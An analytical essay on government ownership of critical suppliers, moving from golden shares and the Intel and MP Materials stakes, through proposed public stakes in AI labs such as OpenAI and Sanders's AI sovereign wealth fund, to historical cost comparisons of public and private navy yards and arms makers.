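Owning the plant does not always give the government a choice of operator either. The Army owns the tank factory in Lima, Ohio, but General Dynamics, which runs it, is the only American company still building main battle tanks. In 2013 Britain tried to hire a contractor to run its defence purchasing agency and gave up when only one bidder remained. In 2021 Britain ended almost three decades of contractor management at its nuclear weapons establishment and put the company that runs it directly under the Ministry of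 Defence.

### Vetoes without profits

The British government holds a £1 special share in BAE Systems, which builds the country's submarines and fighters. The share pays no dividend, but BAE needs ministers' consent to change the rules that limit any foreign holder to 15 per cent of the votes and require a British chief executive and a mostly British board. The government also holds a special share in Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors. That share protects the same limit on foreign holdings and also covers the sale of major assets.

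These shares keep a supplier from coming under foreign control. They do not affect its prices or delivery times, for which Britain relies on its price formula and contracts. When BAE tried to merge with the European aerospace group EADS in 2012, the special share gave British ministers a strong position in the talks, but the talks ended mainly because of German objections.

The American golden share in US Steel gives the government more say in day-to-day business. President Trump demanded it in June 2025 before he let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14.9 billion. The president can veto a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, a transfer of production abroad, or a cut in the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028. He can also block some plant closures and appoint one director. Trump holds these rights while he is in office, and they then pass to the Treasury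 and Commerce departments.

The administration used this power within three months. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the government would use the golden share to prevent it, and US Steel dropped the plan.

Nippon bore the whole cost of keeping the works open, so the government had less reason to ask whether the jobs were worth the money. A veto is also better at blocking decisions than at producing them. The president can use the golden share to stop US Steel from closing a mill, but not to make it design a better steel.

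### Profits without votes

In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 a share. It paid the $8.9 billion out of grants Intel had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. This makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders but does not forbid it.

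The investment has performed very well so far. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which would make the stake worth about $44 billion, though chip shares in general had also risen. But the deal gave the government less control than the grants had. The grants came with construction milestones and with clauses that let the government reclaim money or share in unexpected profits, and Washington gave up most of these conditions in exchange for the shares.

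The Pentagon's July 2025 deal with the rare-earth producer MP Materials gives the state more influence through the price it pays. For ten years, the Pentagon guarantees MP $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the material in the strongest permanent magnets. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays MP the $50 difference. Once MP's new magnet plant is running, the Pentagon gets 30 per cent of any amount above $110, so at a market price of $130 it would receive $6 a kilogram.

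The guarantee protects MP against Chinese producers, who dominate the market and could drive a newcomer out by cutting prices. The Pentagon's preferred shares and warrants would convert into about 15 per cent of MP, so through this holding it could eventually recover about $7.50 of each $50 it pays. MP's share price doubled within weeks, which, as with Intel, is a good return for an investor. But the Pentagon wants magnets, and it will not know for some years whether it has secured them.

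These deals soon multiplied. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted about $26.7 billion across 30 equity or similar deals. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholding in principle and note that Volkswagen and Renault have long had public owners. They object that the administration has made its deals with almost no public debate.

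### Five per cent of OpenAI

President Trump extended the idea to AI on 5 June 2026, when he told reporters that the public could become a partner in the leading AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the remark to growing hostility to AI among Trump's supporters. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a state-owned sovereign wealth fund. Officials had made no decision, and Trump's promised meeting with AI executives had not yet taken place.

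On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5 per cent stake. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, valued the stake at $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American, based on the company's latest valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI wanted other labs to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Axios expected a deal to need an act of Congress, because the government's Intel purchase rested on the CHIPS Act and no similar law covers AI labs.

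A week later Sam Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what the inaccuracies were or announce a deal.

None of these accounts describes the votes that the government would get. An ordinary 5 per cent stake would not let it block anything, and at OpenAI even a large holding of ordinary shares would not give it control, because a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. The stake would also do little to reduce dependence on a supplier. In the earlier example, where the supplier overcharged the government by 15, a 5 per cent shareholder would get back 0.75.

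The stake could still affect how the government behaves. OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its newest models, and Axios observed that a shareholder would have a financial interest in that decision. If ordering a delay cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a bid for political favour.

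Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes to remove this conflict by separating the government's financial stake from control of the company. A public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The fund would have few or no votes, and the company would get no bailout and no exemption from competition or liability law. This would reduce the danger of favouritism, although the treasury would still gain when the company did well. The shares would also give the government no more say over the company than any small investor has.

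### Half of every class of share

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in their own shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics.

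Companies would have to pay Sanders's proposed AI tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The company would lose no cash and its value would stay the same, but each existing shareholder would own half as much of it. A company such as Google would first have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

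The government would receive half of every class of share, including classes with extra votes. A founder who controlled 60 per cent of the votes would keep 30 per cent. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority. It could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it, but some shareholders almost always fail to vote, so it would usually win.

A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would cast these votes and choose directors. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The directors it chose would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

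The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that one owner would then have directors on the board of every rival. American law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, because rivals with shared directors may stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the fund's directors have the same goals.

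The ban on coordination would probably rule out a joint pause, although a common owner that could ask all the labs to slow down together might be the bill's main attraction for people who worry about a race between them. The commission could press each lab to be careful, but each would still fear losing ground to the others.

The tax would also continue after the first payment, despite its name. Whenever a company sold new shares or paid staff in shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Suppose a lab is worth 200, with 100 shares in the fund and 100 in private hands, and it needs to raise 20 from new investors.

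| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | 200 | 220 |
| Value of the fund's shares | 100 | 110 |
| Value of the existing private owners' shares | 100 | 90 |
| Value of the new investors' shares | 0 | 20 |

The new investors pay 20 for shares worth 20, so they lose nothing. The existing private owners lose 10, half of what the lab raised, to the fund. Labs that depend on selling shares to pay for each new model would have a strong reason to borrow instead or raise less.

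The promised payments to the public are uncertain too. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that 5 per cent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends because the fund could not sell its shares. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit, and Fortune cites a report that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025.

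Lawyers dispute whether Congress may take shares in this way. Supporters writing for the LPE Project compare the plan to a Maryland tax collected in oyster shells, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1929. As of August 2026, the legislation-tracking website BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

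### Control without shares

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis expected "soft nationalisation" of the American AI labs, in which officials would gradually combine many smaller powers over labs that stay in private hands. It argued that Washington would not seize the labs in a new Manhattan Project, for three reasons. Policymakers would fear losing America's lead by removing competition. Taking over labs that are deeply embedded in companies such as Google would be very difficult, legally and practically. And officials could meet most of their security aims without a takeover.

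The group listed 13 sets of powers, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring to stationing government staff inside the lab, and limits on customers range from a duty to report who they are to making a government agency the sole distributor. The group expected officials to use more of these powers as AI became more important to national security, and to turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort. It was making a forecast and did not recommend any of these steps.

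| Power in the 2024 forecast | What had happened by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government access to new models | Officials tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its general release |
| Approval before release | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners until officials agreed to a wider release |
| Limits on customers | Export controls barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and officials lifted them within weeks |
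| Government-appointed directors or executives | No reported case at a frontier lab |
| Merger of labs into a federal agency | No reported case |

The forecast was right on its main point, that the government would gain a say over releases without owning a share, but events differed from it in three ways. Officials retreated at the end of June, lifting the export controls after Anthropic added safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The government gained some of its control through pressure, without any settled legal procedure. OpenAI itself approached the White House about a stake, whereas the forecast treated the government as the party seeking control.

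"Nationalisation" becomes a less useful term the more it covers. Kalash counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government orders as nationalisation, and so concludes that it has already begun in AI. By that definition, the United States nationalised its aircraft industry long ago. A more useful test for a buyer is whether the state can decide matters the contract leaves open. In June 2026 the US government could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but that power did not let it tell Anthropic's researchers what to build.

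### Public models beside private ones

The state can also leave the private labs alone and build an alternative. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) proposes that public bodies pay for open AI models and also run them for the public. Many companies already give models away, but a free model is of little use to people without the computers and engineers to operate it. A company can also stop releasing models or tighten the licence, which leaves users dependent on its goodwill.

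A public model would give a government that buys AI a fallback, much as public navy yards once did beside private shipbuilders. It can lower the price of a private model even if the government never uses it. Suppose a private model is worth 100 to the government and costs 60 to supply, and nobody else can provide one. With equal bargaining power, the two sides split the gain of 40, and the price is 80. Now suppose a public model would also cost 60 to run but would be worth 80. The government could gain 20 without the private supplier, so the two sides split only the remaining 20, and the price falls to 70. A public model worth 60 or less would not affect the price.

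A public model therefore helps with bargaining only if it is fairly close to the best private ones, and few have been. Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most complete examples of a public model. Two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a public supercomputer with text in more than 1,000 languages, and released it in September 2025. Unlike the leading private labs, they published the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data along with the model. The larger version performed about as well as open models that private companies had released the year before, well behind the frontier.

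Public alternatives fall short mainly because of scale. Tan and colleagues report that European countries used public supercomputers to train separate models for their own languages, which left each project with too little computing power to reach the frontier. They also concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot keep up the testing. A well-funded public lab might avoid this, but it would have to match private spending on each new generation of models.

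Publicly owned computers may be a better investment because they outlast any single frontier model, and the state can lend them to whoever has the most promising design. Tan and colleagues describe several examples. BigScience, an international project led by the company Hugging Face, trained the large language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The non-profit LAION used German and Italian machines to train image models that matched or beat similar models from closed labs at release. In these cases the state supplied the machines, while outsiders chose the work and gave the results away, which is nearly the reverse of the arrangement at Sandia.

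India subsidises computing for its AI companies, and Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. The government could instead ask for a guaranteed right to use any model Sarvam builds with the subsidised computing, which would better protect it if the company later raised its prices or refused to sell.

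## Does ownership change cost and quality? The historical record

Hart and colleagues predict that costs will always be lower under private ownership than under public ownership, but that quality could be higher or lower. Economists have had many chances to test the prediction about costs, because governments had raised more than $1 trillion from selling state enterprises by the end of 1999. Defence offers fewer cases, but some involve products that a country could not easily buy elsewhere.

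### What the general studies found

In *From State to Market*, Megginson and Netter (2001) surveyed the research on privatisation and concluded that it usually "works", in that firms become more efficient and more profitable. Much of the supporting evidence comes from comparing state and private firms. Dewenter and Malatesta, for example, compared the two among the world's 500 largest companies in 1975, 1985 and 1995. After allowing for size, industry and the business cycle, they found that the private companies were much more profitable, had less debt and used less labour.

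Such comparisons can mislead because governments do not choose at random which firms to own, a difficulty known as the selection problem. Suppose ten steelmakers have equally good managers, but five have old plants and lose 2 per cent a year, while the five with new plants earn 8 per cent. If the government nationalises the loss-makers, state firms' returns will be 10 percentage points lower on average than private firms', although ownership had no effect on performance. If the government then modernises two of the plants and sells them once they earn 8 per cent, privatisation will also look like a success.

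Megginson and Netter describe a rare case in which the government's choice of firms mostly doesn't bias the comparison with private ones. During the Second World War, the US government took over the German and Japanese shareholdings in American companies, choosing the firms because of who owned them, not how they performed. Kole and Mulherin studied 17 of these firms, in which the government held between 35 and 100 per cent of the shares for up to 23 years, and found no significant difference in performance from private firms in the same industries. However, they could find comparable private firms for only five of the 17, and the government acted as a passive investor that meant to sell.

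Competition also makes the effect of ownership hard to isolate. State enterprises are often monopolies, and governments often open a market to rivals at about the time they sell the old monopoly. If prices then fall, either change could be the cause. Kole and Mulherin studied firms that all had competitors, and they think this competition forced the firms to be efficient whoever owned them.

Ehrlich and colleagues tried to separate the effect of ownership from that of competition by studying 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983. They estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership would eventually lower costs by an extra 1.7 to 1.9 per cent a year, however much competition the airline faced. Over ten years that would make costs about a sixth lower. Selling only part of an airline had little effect. If the same holds for other industries, neither a minority state shareholding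 like the one in Intel nor the sale of a minority stake in a state firm should change efficiency much.

Other studies found large improvements in state enterprises that were not sold. Polish state factories did better in the three years after 1990, when the government freed prices, let in imports and made clear that it would not bail them out. Li attributed 87 per cent of productivity growth in 272 Chinese state enterprises in the 1980s to better incentives and pay. But Shirley and Xu found no gain in profitability or labour productivity from similar incentive contracts in 12 state monopolies. They blamed governments that broke their promises and officials who could not negotiate or monitor the contracts well. A state-owned critical supplier would more closely resemble these monopolies than Li's factories.

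Later reviewers have been more cautious about privatisation. Radic, Ravasi and Munir (2021), in *Privatization*, point out that some sales failed to deliver what their supporters expected. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* describes a project by Aguilera and colleagues that pooled 193 studies from 131 countries. It attributes weak financial results in state firms to owners who pursue several conflicting aims. Such aims also make profit a poor measure for comparing state and private firms. A state arms factory that keeps a spare production line for wartime will earn less than one that does not, and its owner may accept that. Del Bo, Florio and colleagues (2025), in *State-Owned Enterprises in Developed Market Economies*, therefore compare firms on productivity, innovation and environmental performance as well as profit.

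### The navy yards as a yardstick

The US Navy has long used both its own shipyards and private ones, so it offers the longest comparison in defence. Supporters of the navy yards valued them partly because their costs could serve as a yardstick for what private suppliers ought to charge.

The Nye Committee found that navy yards built cruisers for about $2.1 million less than private yards in 1927 and $1.8 million less in 1929. In 1933 a navy yard's estimate for a cruiser was $1.1 million below the lowest private fixed-price bid and $5.4 million below the highest. These figures are only limited evidence for public ownership, because private builders made profits of $2.2 million to $2.9 million on each cruiser they won in 1927, more than that year's gap. They may therefore have built the ships at least as cheaply as the navy yards and then charged more for them. If so, the public could have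 saved the money without owning every shipyard, if the Navy had used its own yards' costs to push private prices down.

The Navy was in no position to compare its own yards' costs with those of private builders. Navy yards did not learn what speed or fuel consumption the private bidders were guaranteeing until the Navy had opened the bids, so the two sides were not pricing the same ship. The Navy had never examined private builders' costs either. Its officials told Congress that the profit on the cruiser *Chester* was $983,000, about a third of what the builder reported to the Nye Committee. According to the committee, private yards opposed navy-yard construction so strongly that one Newport News executive would have preferred no naval bill at all to one that gave navy yards a share. The Shipbuilders Council of America replied to the committee's majority in the 105-page *Commercial shipyards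 and the navy* (1937).

Private builders later produced figures that favoured private yards. Ernst and Ernst's *Survey of Cost Differentials and Other Factors* (1971), prepared for the same trade association, put the cost of ship work in navy yards at more than twice that in private yards. The accountants estimated that navy yards used 39 to 52 per cent more hours on similar conversion jobs and that each hour cost 49 per cent more. They measured the cost of an hour by "value added per production worker hour", which economists normally treat as a measure of productivity. The estimate of hours is more informative, but it comes from a single conversion programme.

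A direct test in 1986 found a much smaller gap. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Public vs. Private*, the Navy sent two similar amphibious ships for overhaul, one to a private yard in Oregon and the other to its own yard at Long Beach, California. The Navy's yard cost about 8 per cent more. Both yards finished early and did work of similar quality. An older study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the Navy, covered 40 submarine overhauls from the 1970s. It estimated that private yards cost 7 per cent less and found no general difference in quality or timeliness.

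### When the yards had to compete

From 1985 the Navy made public and private yards bid against each other for repair work. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1988) reports that public yards won 80 per cent of the work by value in the first three years. According to GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1990), public yards had won the work on 21 submarines and 5 surface ships, and private yards the work on 4 submarines and 38 surface ships.

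The submarine results then reversed, and private yards won 89 per cent of the contests held from fiscal year 1993. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* (1994) traced this largely to the bidding rules. Public yards had to include a proportional share of overheads such as management, security and idle docks in their bids, while private yards could bid below cost if the Navy judged them responsible firms. GAO thought the public yards could do the submarine work more cheaply.

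In the same year, the Center for Naval Analyses published a study of 259 public-private contests for military repairs, 76 of them for submarines. For ships, it found that more competition saved 20 to 40 per cent, whichever side won. These savings are several times the gap between public and private yards in the 1986 test. The finding supports the advocates of competition, although a public yard supplied some of that competition.

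Some of the saving may have disappeared after the Navy signed the contracts. In GAO's 1990 figures, final costs on 55 completed ships were 23 per cent above the award prices. If competition cut the price of a job from 100 to 80 and the bill then rose by 23 per cent, the Navy would pay about 98. Some of the increase must have come from extra repairs that any yard would have charged for, so the true saving in this example lies between 2 and 20.

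### Where the overheads went

The most careful comparison is the Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Submarine Maintenance at Public and Private Shipyards* (2019), which covers 146 mid-sized overhauls of Los Angeles class attack submarines between 1993 and 2017. Private yards did 29 of them, at an average cost 31 per cent lower than at public yards.

| Period | Private yards: overhauls | Private yards: average cost ($ million, 2018 prices) | Public yards: average cost | Private cost relative to public | Days in yard, private / public |
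|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 17 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 52 per cent lower | 72 / 88 |
| 1999–2006 | 5 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 21 per cent lower | 124 / 104 |
| 2007–2017 | 7 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 3 per cent lower | 206 / 171 |

The average gap of 31 per cent is partly due to timing, because private yards did most of their work in the 1990s, when every overhaul was cheaper. If they had spread their overhauls across the three periods in the same proportions as the public yards, the gap would have been about 22 per cent. However, CBO's statistical adjustment for the submarines' age and maintenance plans raises the gap to 35 per cent.

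The Navy originally said that its own yards were about 20 per cent cheaper than private ones. Until the late 1990s, public yards charged the Navy for each job, including overheads. Between 1999 and 2007 they moved to a fixed annual budget, and the Navy's cost database stopped recording their overheads, while private yards' bills still included theirs. CBO reached a different result after adding an estimate for the missing costs.

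The effect can be large enough to reverse a cost comparison. Suppose a public yard spends $30 million on labour and materials for an overhaul, and a private yard charges $40 million for the same work.

| Overheads as a share of the public yard's full cost | Public yard's full cost ($ million) | Private yard's price compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 30 | 33 per cent higher |
| 35 per cent, about the share in recent Navy budget documents | 46 | 13 per cent lower |
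| 48 per cent, the average under the old system | 58 | 31 per cent lower |

Counting every overhead is not always right either. If the Navy will keep a dock open whatever happens, sending one submarine elsewhere does not save the cost of the dock. Officials deciding where to do a single overhaul should compare only the costs that would change, but they should count all costs when deciding whether to keep the yard. Some overheads also pay for being ready for an emergency. MarineLink's *Is It Time to Take the Public Shipyards Private?*, a trade-press argument for selling the yards in the 1980s, concedes that comparisons of output per worker ignore what public yards spend on this.

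The gap may have closed because the Navy's policy changed. From the mid-2000s it sent submarines to private yards only when its own yards were full, which left private yards out of practice at maintenance and public yards without competitors. The data include only one private overhaul after 2010, so they provide little evidence about relative costs since then.

The price of maintenance also excludes the value of the time a vessel is out of service. CBO's *Maintenance Delays for Conventional Navy Ships* (2025) estimates that having a destroyer available is worth about $600,000 a day. If a submarine were worth the same, the extra 35 days that private yards took in 2007–17 would cost the Navy $21 million in lost availability, far more than the $1.7 million it saved on the bill.

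Both public and private yards now finish work late. CBO examined 314 overhauls of destroyers and amphibious ships, mostly in private yards, and found that they took 33 per cent longer on average than the Navy's final schedules allowed. Industry representatives and some Navy officials blamed contracts that reward low cost over punctuality, although other officials disagreed. Public yards, which do most of the nuclear work, have too few workers. CBO's *The Capacity of the Navy's Shipyards to Maintain Its Submarines* (2021) projected that the submarine fleet's maintenance needs would exceed those yards' capacity in 25 of the next 30 years. Changing who owns the yards would not by itself provide more trained welders or get parts ordered earlier.

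### State arms makers abroad

India tried to improve its arms factories without selling them. Until 2021 its Ordnance Factory Board ran 41 factories with about 70,000 employees as part of the defence ministry. The factories supplied the armed forces at cost, so they had little reason to keep costs down. Quality was a worse problem. An internal Indian Army report leaked in 2020 blamed faulty ammunition for hundreds of accidents and 27 deaths over about six years. The board disputed how many of the accidents were its fault.

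In October 2021 the government split the board into seven companies, all still fully state-owned. Six of them reported a profit in the first six months, whereas by the ministry's calculation the same groups of factories had averaged losses over the previous three years. This is weak evidence of greater efficiency, because the government had also changed how it paid the factories, given them large advances and turned existing orders into contracts, all of which would improve the accounts even if production costs did not fall. Munitions India, the ammunition company, has since increased its exports, but the war in Ukraine raised demand for shells everywhere. A fall in the army's accident rate would be stronger evidence for public ownership, because accidents matter more to soldiers than the companies' profits.

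France made a similar change earlier. In 1990 it turned its land-weapons arsenals into a state-owned company, GIAT, which then lost money for more than a decade, including on a large sale of Leclerc tanks to the United Arab Emirates. The state covered the losses with several billion euros of new capital, a clear case of Kornai's soft budget constraint. After deep job cuts, the company took the name Nexter in 2006 and became profitable while still state-owned. Its history shows that a state owner can cut costs but can also delay doing so for years. The French state also owns minority stakes in the listed firms Thales and Safran, which sell to many governments and to civilian customers.

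State ownership has had opposite results within Israel's defence industry. Israel Military Industries, which made ammunition and small arms, lost money for years, and the government sold it to the private firm Elbit in 2018 for about $500 million. Rafael, the main developer of the Iron Dome missile defence system, was once a loss-making branch of the defence ministry but has been mostly profitable since it became a state-owned company in 2002. Israel Aerospace Industries, also state-owned, earns large profits. Both sell much of their output abroad, where they must compete for orders. But the government sold the weakest firm, so a simple comparison of Elbit with the remaining state companies would be biased in favour of state ownership.

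China's state-owned defence groups do not publish the costs of individual weapons, so outsiders cannot compare their prices with American ones. Evidence on Chinese companies more broadly is mixed. Megginson and Netter summarise a study of 825 listed companies in which wholly private firms outperformed those with some state ownership. Among the partly state-owned firms, value tended to fall as the state's share rose, but to increase once the share passed 45 per cent. One possible reason is that the state has more to lose from poor management when it is the dominant shareholder.

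### Two privatisations

In 2001 the Ministry of Defence split up Britain's defence research agency, keeping the most sensitive research in a public laboratory and turning the rest into a company, QinetiQ. In early 2003 it sold about a third of QinetiQ to the American investment firm Carlyle for £42 million, and in 2006 it floated the company on the stock market at a value of about £1.3 billion.

In 2007 the National Audit Office found that taxpayers had gained from the sale but could have gained more. The ministry had chosen Carlyle as preferred bidder while important terms were still open, so it negotiated those terms without a competing bidder. QinetiQ's ten most senior managers had invested about £540,000 in total, and their shares were worth about £107 million at the flotation, almost 200 times as much. The auditors accepted that managers needed an incentive but thought this one far larger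 than necessary.

These findings concern the price of a company and do not show whether Britain got better or cheaper research afterwards. The ministry also signed a 25-year contract, worth up to £5.6 billion, for QinetiQ to run its test ranges. This replaced the ministry's own staff with a sole supplier, and the ministry has since had to renegotiate the terms. The QinetiQ case therefore partly supports both sides, because a private firm grew a business that officials had undervalued, but the state became dependent on that firm.

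The sale of the US Enrichment Corporation put a more sensitive product at risk. The company used two government plants built during the Cold War to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. It was also the American government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. In 1998 the government sold it to private investors for about $1.9 billion.

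The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who advised President Clinton, had warned against the sale because the company's profits conflicted with national security. Buying Russian uranium kept it away from potential bomb makers but displaced production at the company's own plants, so a private owner would want to buy only at a profitable price. A government department could have bought the uranium at a loss. This conflict resembles the one that Hart and colleagues model.

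The company stopped enrichment at its Ohio plant in 2001 and at its Kentucky plant in 2013. It went bankrupt in March 2014 and re-emerged that September as Centrus Energy. The closures left the United States without a large enrichment plant of its own design, which it needs for military purposes because foreign suppliers usually restrict their technology to peaceful uses. The main commercial plant in the country belongs to Urenco, which is owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities.

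Private ownership was only part of the cause. The plants used an old process that consumed far more electricity than foreign rivals' centrifuges. The government had cancelled its own centrifuge programme in 1985 to pursue a laser method that never reached production. The 2011 Fukushima accident then reduced demand for reactor fuel. A public owner might have made the same technical mistake, but it could have kept a plant open at a loss. Federal money kept the centrifuge work going, so privatisation did not free taxpayers from the cost.

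### Two returns to public hands

In 2021 Britain brought two critical suppliers back under public control. One was the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. A consortium of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco had run it under a 25-year contract from 2000. The Ministry of Defence ended the contract early and took direct control of the operating company that July. It already owned the sites, so it did not have to buy any plant. It said it wanted a simpler relationship with AWE and more flexibility in managing the deterrent.

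In 2020 the National Audit Office reported that a new warhead assembly building at the site would cost £1.8 billion instead of £734 million and was six years late. It found similar problems at two other nuclear construction projects, one run by Rolls-Royce and one by BAE Systems. In each case work had started before the design was mature, and the ministry bore most of the risk of higher costs. Public ownership does not automatically fix these faults of planning and contract type.

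The change in AWE's ownership gives the ministry more control, since it no longer has to renegotiate with a contractor when the warhead programme changes. There is no evidence yet that it has lowered costs. Spending would have risen under any manager because the government has meanwhile begun work on a new warhead, and AWE's late projects began under the previous manager.

Sheffield Forgemasters is the only British company that can make the largest steel castings and forgings for nuclear submarines, but it could not afford to replace its ageing equipment. The Ministry of Defence bought it in 2021 for £2.56 million and planned to invest up to £400 million over ten years. The main cost of public ownership was therefore the overdue investment, which the state would have had to finance in some form to keep the company in business.

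A subsidy or a long-term contract could also have paid for a new forging press. But a lender or shareholder would then have shared in the benefit, and the ministry would have had to write terms in advance for what happened if the company later failed or changed hands. As owner, it can decide that when the time comes. Comparing the firm's profits with those of private steelmakers again raises the selection problem, because the state took the firm over when nobody else would pay for its repairs. The ministry can more usefully measure whether submarine parts arrive on time and without defects, though it will take years to judge the new equipment that way.

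### When ownership makes the difference

Where several yards can do a job, competition has usually affected the price more than ownership has. On a $50 million overhaul, the 3 per cent gap of 2007–17 is worth $1.5 million and the 8 per cent gap of the 1986 test $4 million. The Center for Naval Analyses estimated that competition saved $10 million to $20 million on a job of that size. The large private advantage of the mid-1990s is an exception, but it appeared just after the Navy's contests had pushed prices down.

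Contract type explains cost overruns and delays better than ownership does. Britain's nuclear builders overspent at both state-owned and privately owned sites because the ministry carried the risk, and American destroyers have been delayed in private yards whose contracts may reward low cost over speed.

Ownership matters most when the state depends on a sole supplier that cannot cover its costs. The US Enrichment Corporation's shareholders had no reason to keep losing money on a plant that the government might need in 20 years, whereas the British government had a reason to replace Forgemasters' equipment. A state can buy the same commitment from a private firm, but it must then specify in advance how much spare capacity it wants and for how long, and keep paying for it. A public owner can also fail to keep paying for capacity, as the shortage of workers in the American navy yards shows.

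The evidence is weakest on quality. Most of these studies measured profit, price or days in the yard because those numbers were available. CBO could not assess the quality of submarine repairs from its data and relied on the Navy's assurance that it was consistent across yards. In the model of Hart and colleagues, the choice between public and private ownership depends on harm that no contract specifies and no database records, which is also the hardest thing to find in the historical record.

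## Which arrangements produce new technology?

Cost comparisons assume that the product already exists, but a government that depends on a supplier of fighter engines or AI models also needs someone to invent the next one. In the model of Hart and colleagues, a private owner puts more effort into improvements than a public employee whom the state can easily replace, and critics of public ownership conclude that it slows invention. They suspect the same of regulated monopolies, because a company with a guaranteed return has little to fear from a rival with a better idea. History only partly supports these criticisms, and it suggests that an arrangement that works well for inventing something may work poorly for producing it reliably in quantity.

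### State designers and private builders

Britain's Royal Aircraft Factory at Farnborough grew out of the Army's balloon depot, and before the First World War it often produced better designs than private firms. In 1912 the War Office held a contest for aeroplanes and tested 31 of them. Captain Burgoyne, an MP who defended the Factory in a debate recorded in Hansard (1917), said that its B.E.2 then beat the winner on every point. The government also offered £5,000 for the best engine, but the winning engine proved impractical in service and the Army used the Factory's design.

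The Factory's research chief, Edward Busk, next proposed an aeroplane that would stay level without the pilot's help. The War Office refused the £5,000 it would cost, so the superintendent rebuilt an old B.E.2 to Busk's ideas. The resulting B.E.2c was ready two months before the war. In this case public employees took the initiative, and the ministry that employed them hindered them.

The state did most of the design work on Britain's wartime aeroplanes, but private firms built nearly all of them. According to Hansard (1916), by August 1916 the Factory had made 50 aeroplanes early in the war, a few experimental machines and four engines, which was under 2 per cent of Britain's wartime aeroplanes. Most of its 4,222 staff worked on experiments, repairs and spare parts, while private firms built aircraft to its drawings. Between August 1914 and March 1916, the Army's orders for Factory designs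 were worth about twice its orders for private ones.

This arrangement failed when the German Fokker E.I fighter appeared in 1915. The B.E.2c was a steady platform for observation, but its stability made it hard to manoeuvre and it had no defensive gun. History of War's *Royal Aircraft Factory B.E.2c* calls it a "sitting duck" for the Fokker, yet it stayed in use on the Western Front well into 1917. Grace's Guide's *Royal Aircraft Factory* also counts a later Factory type, the B.E.12, as a failure.

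The Navy refused to rely on the Royal Aircraft Factory and bought from private designers such as Thomas Sopwith and the Short brothers. The University of Southampton's *Waterloo warfare and wind tunnels* (2015) recounts that critics held up the Navy's aircraft as proof that private designers were more inventive. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two services wanted aircraft for different work. The Factory also later designed the S.E.5, one of Britain's best fighters of 1917 and 1918.

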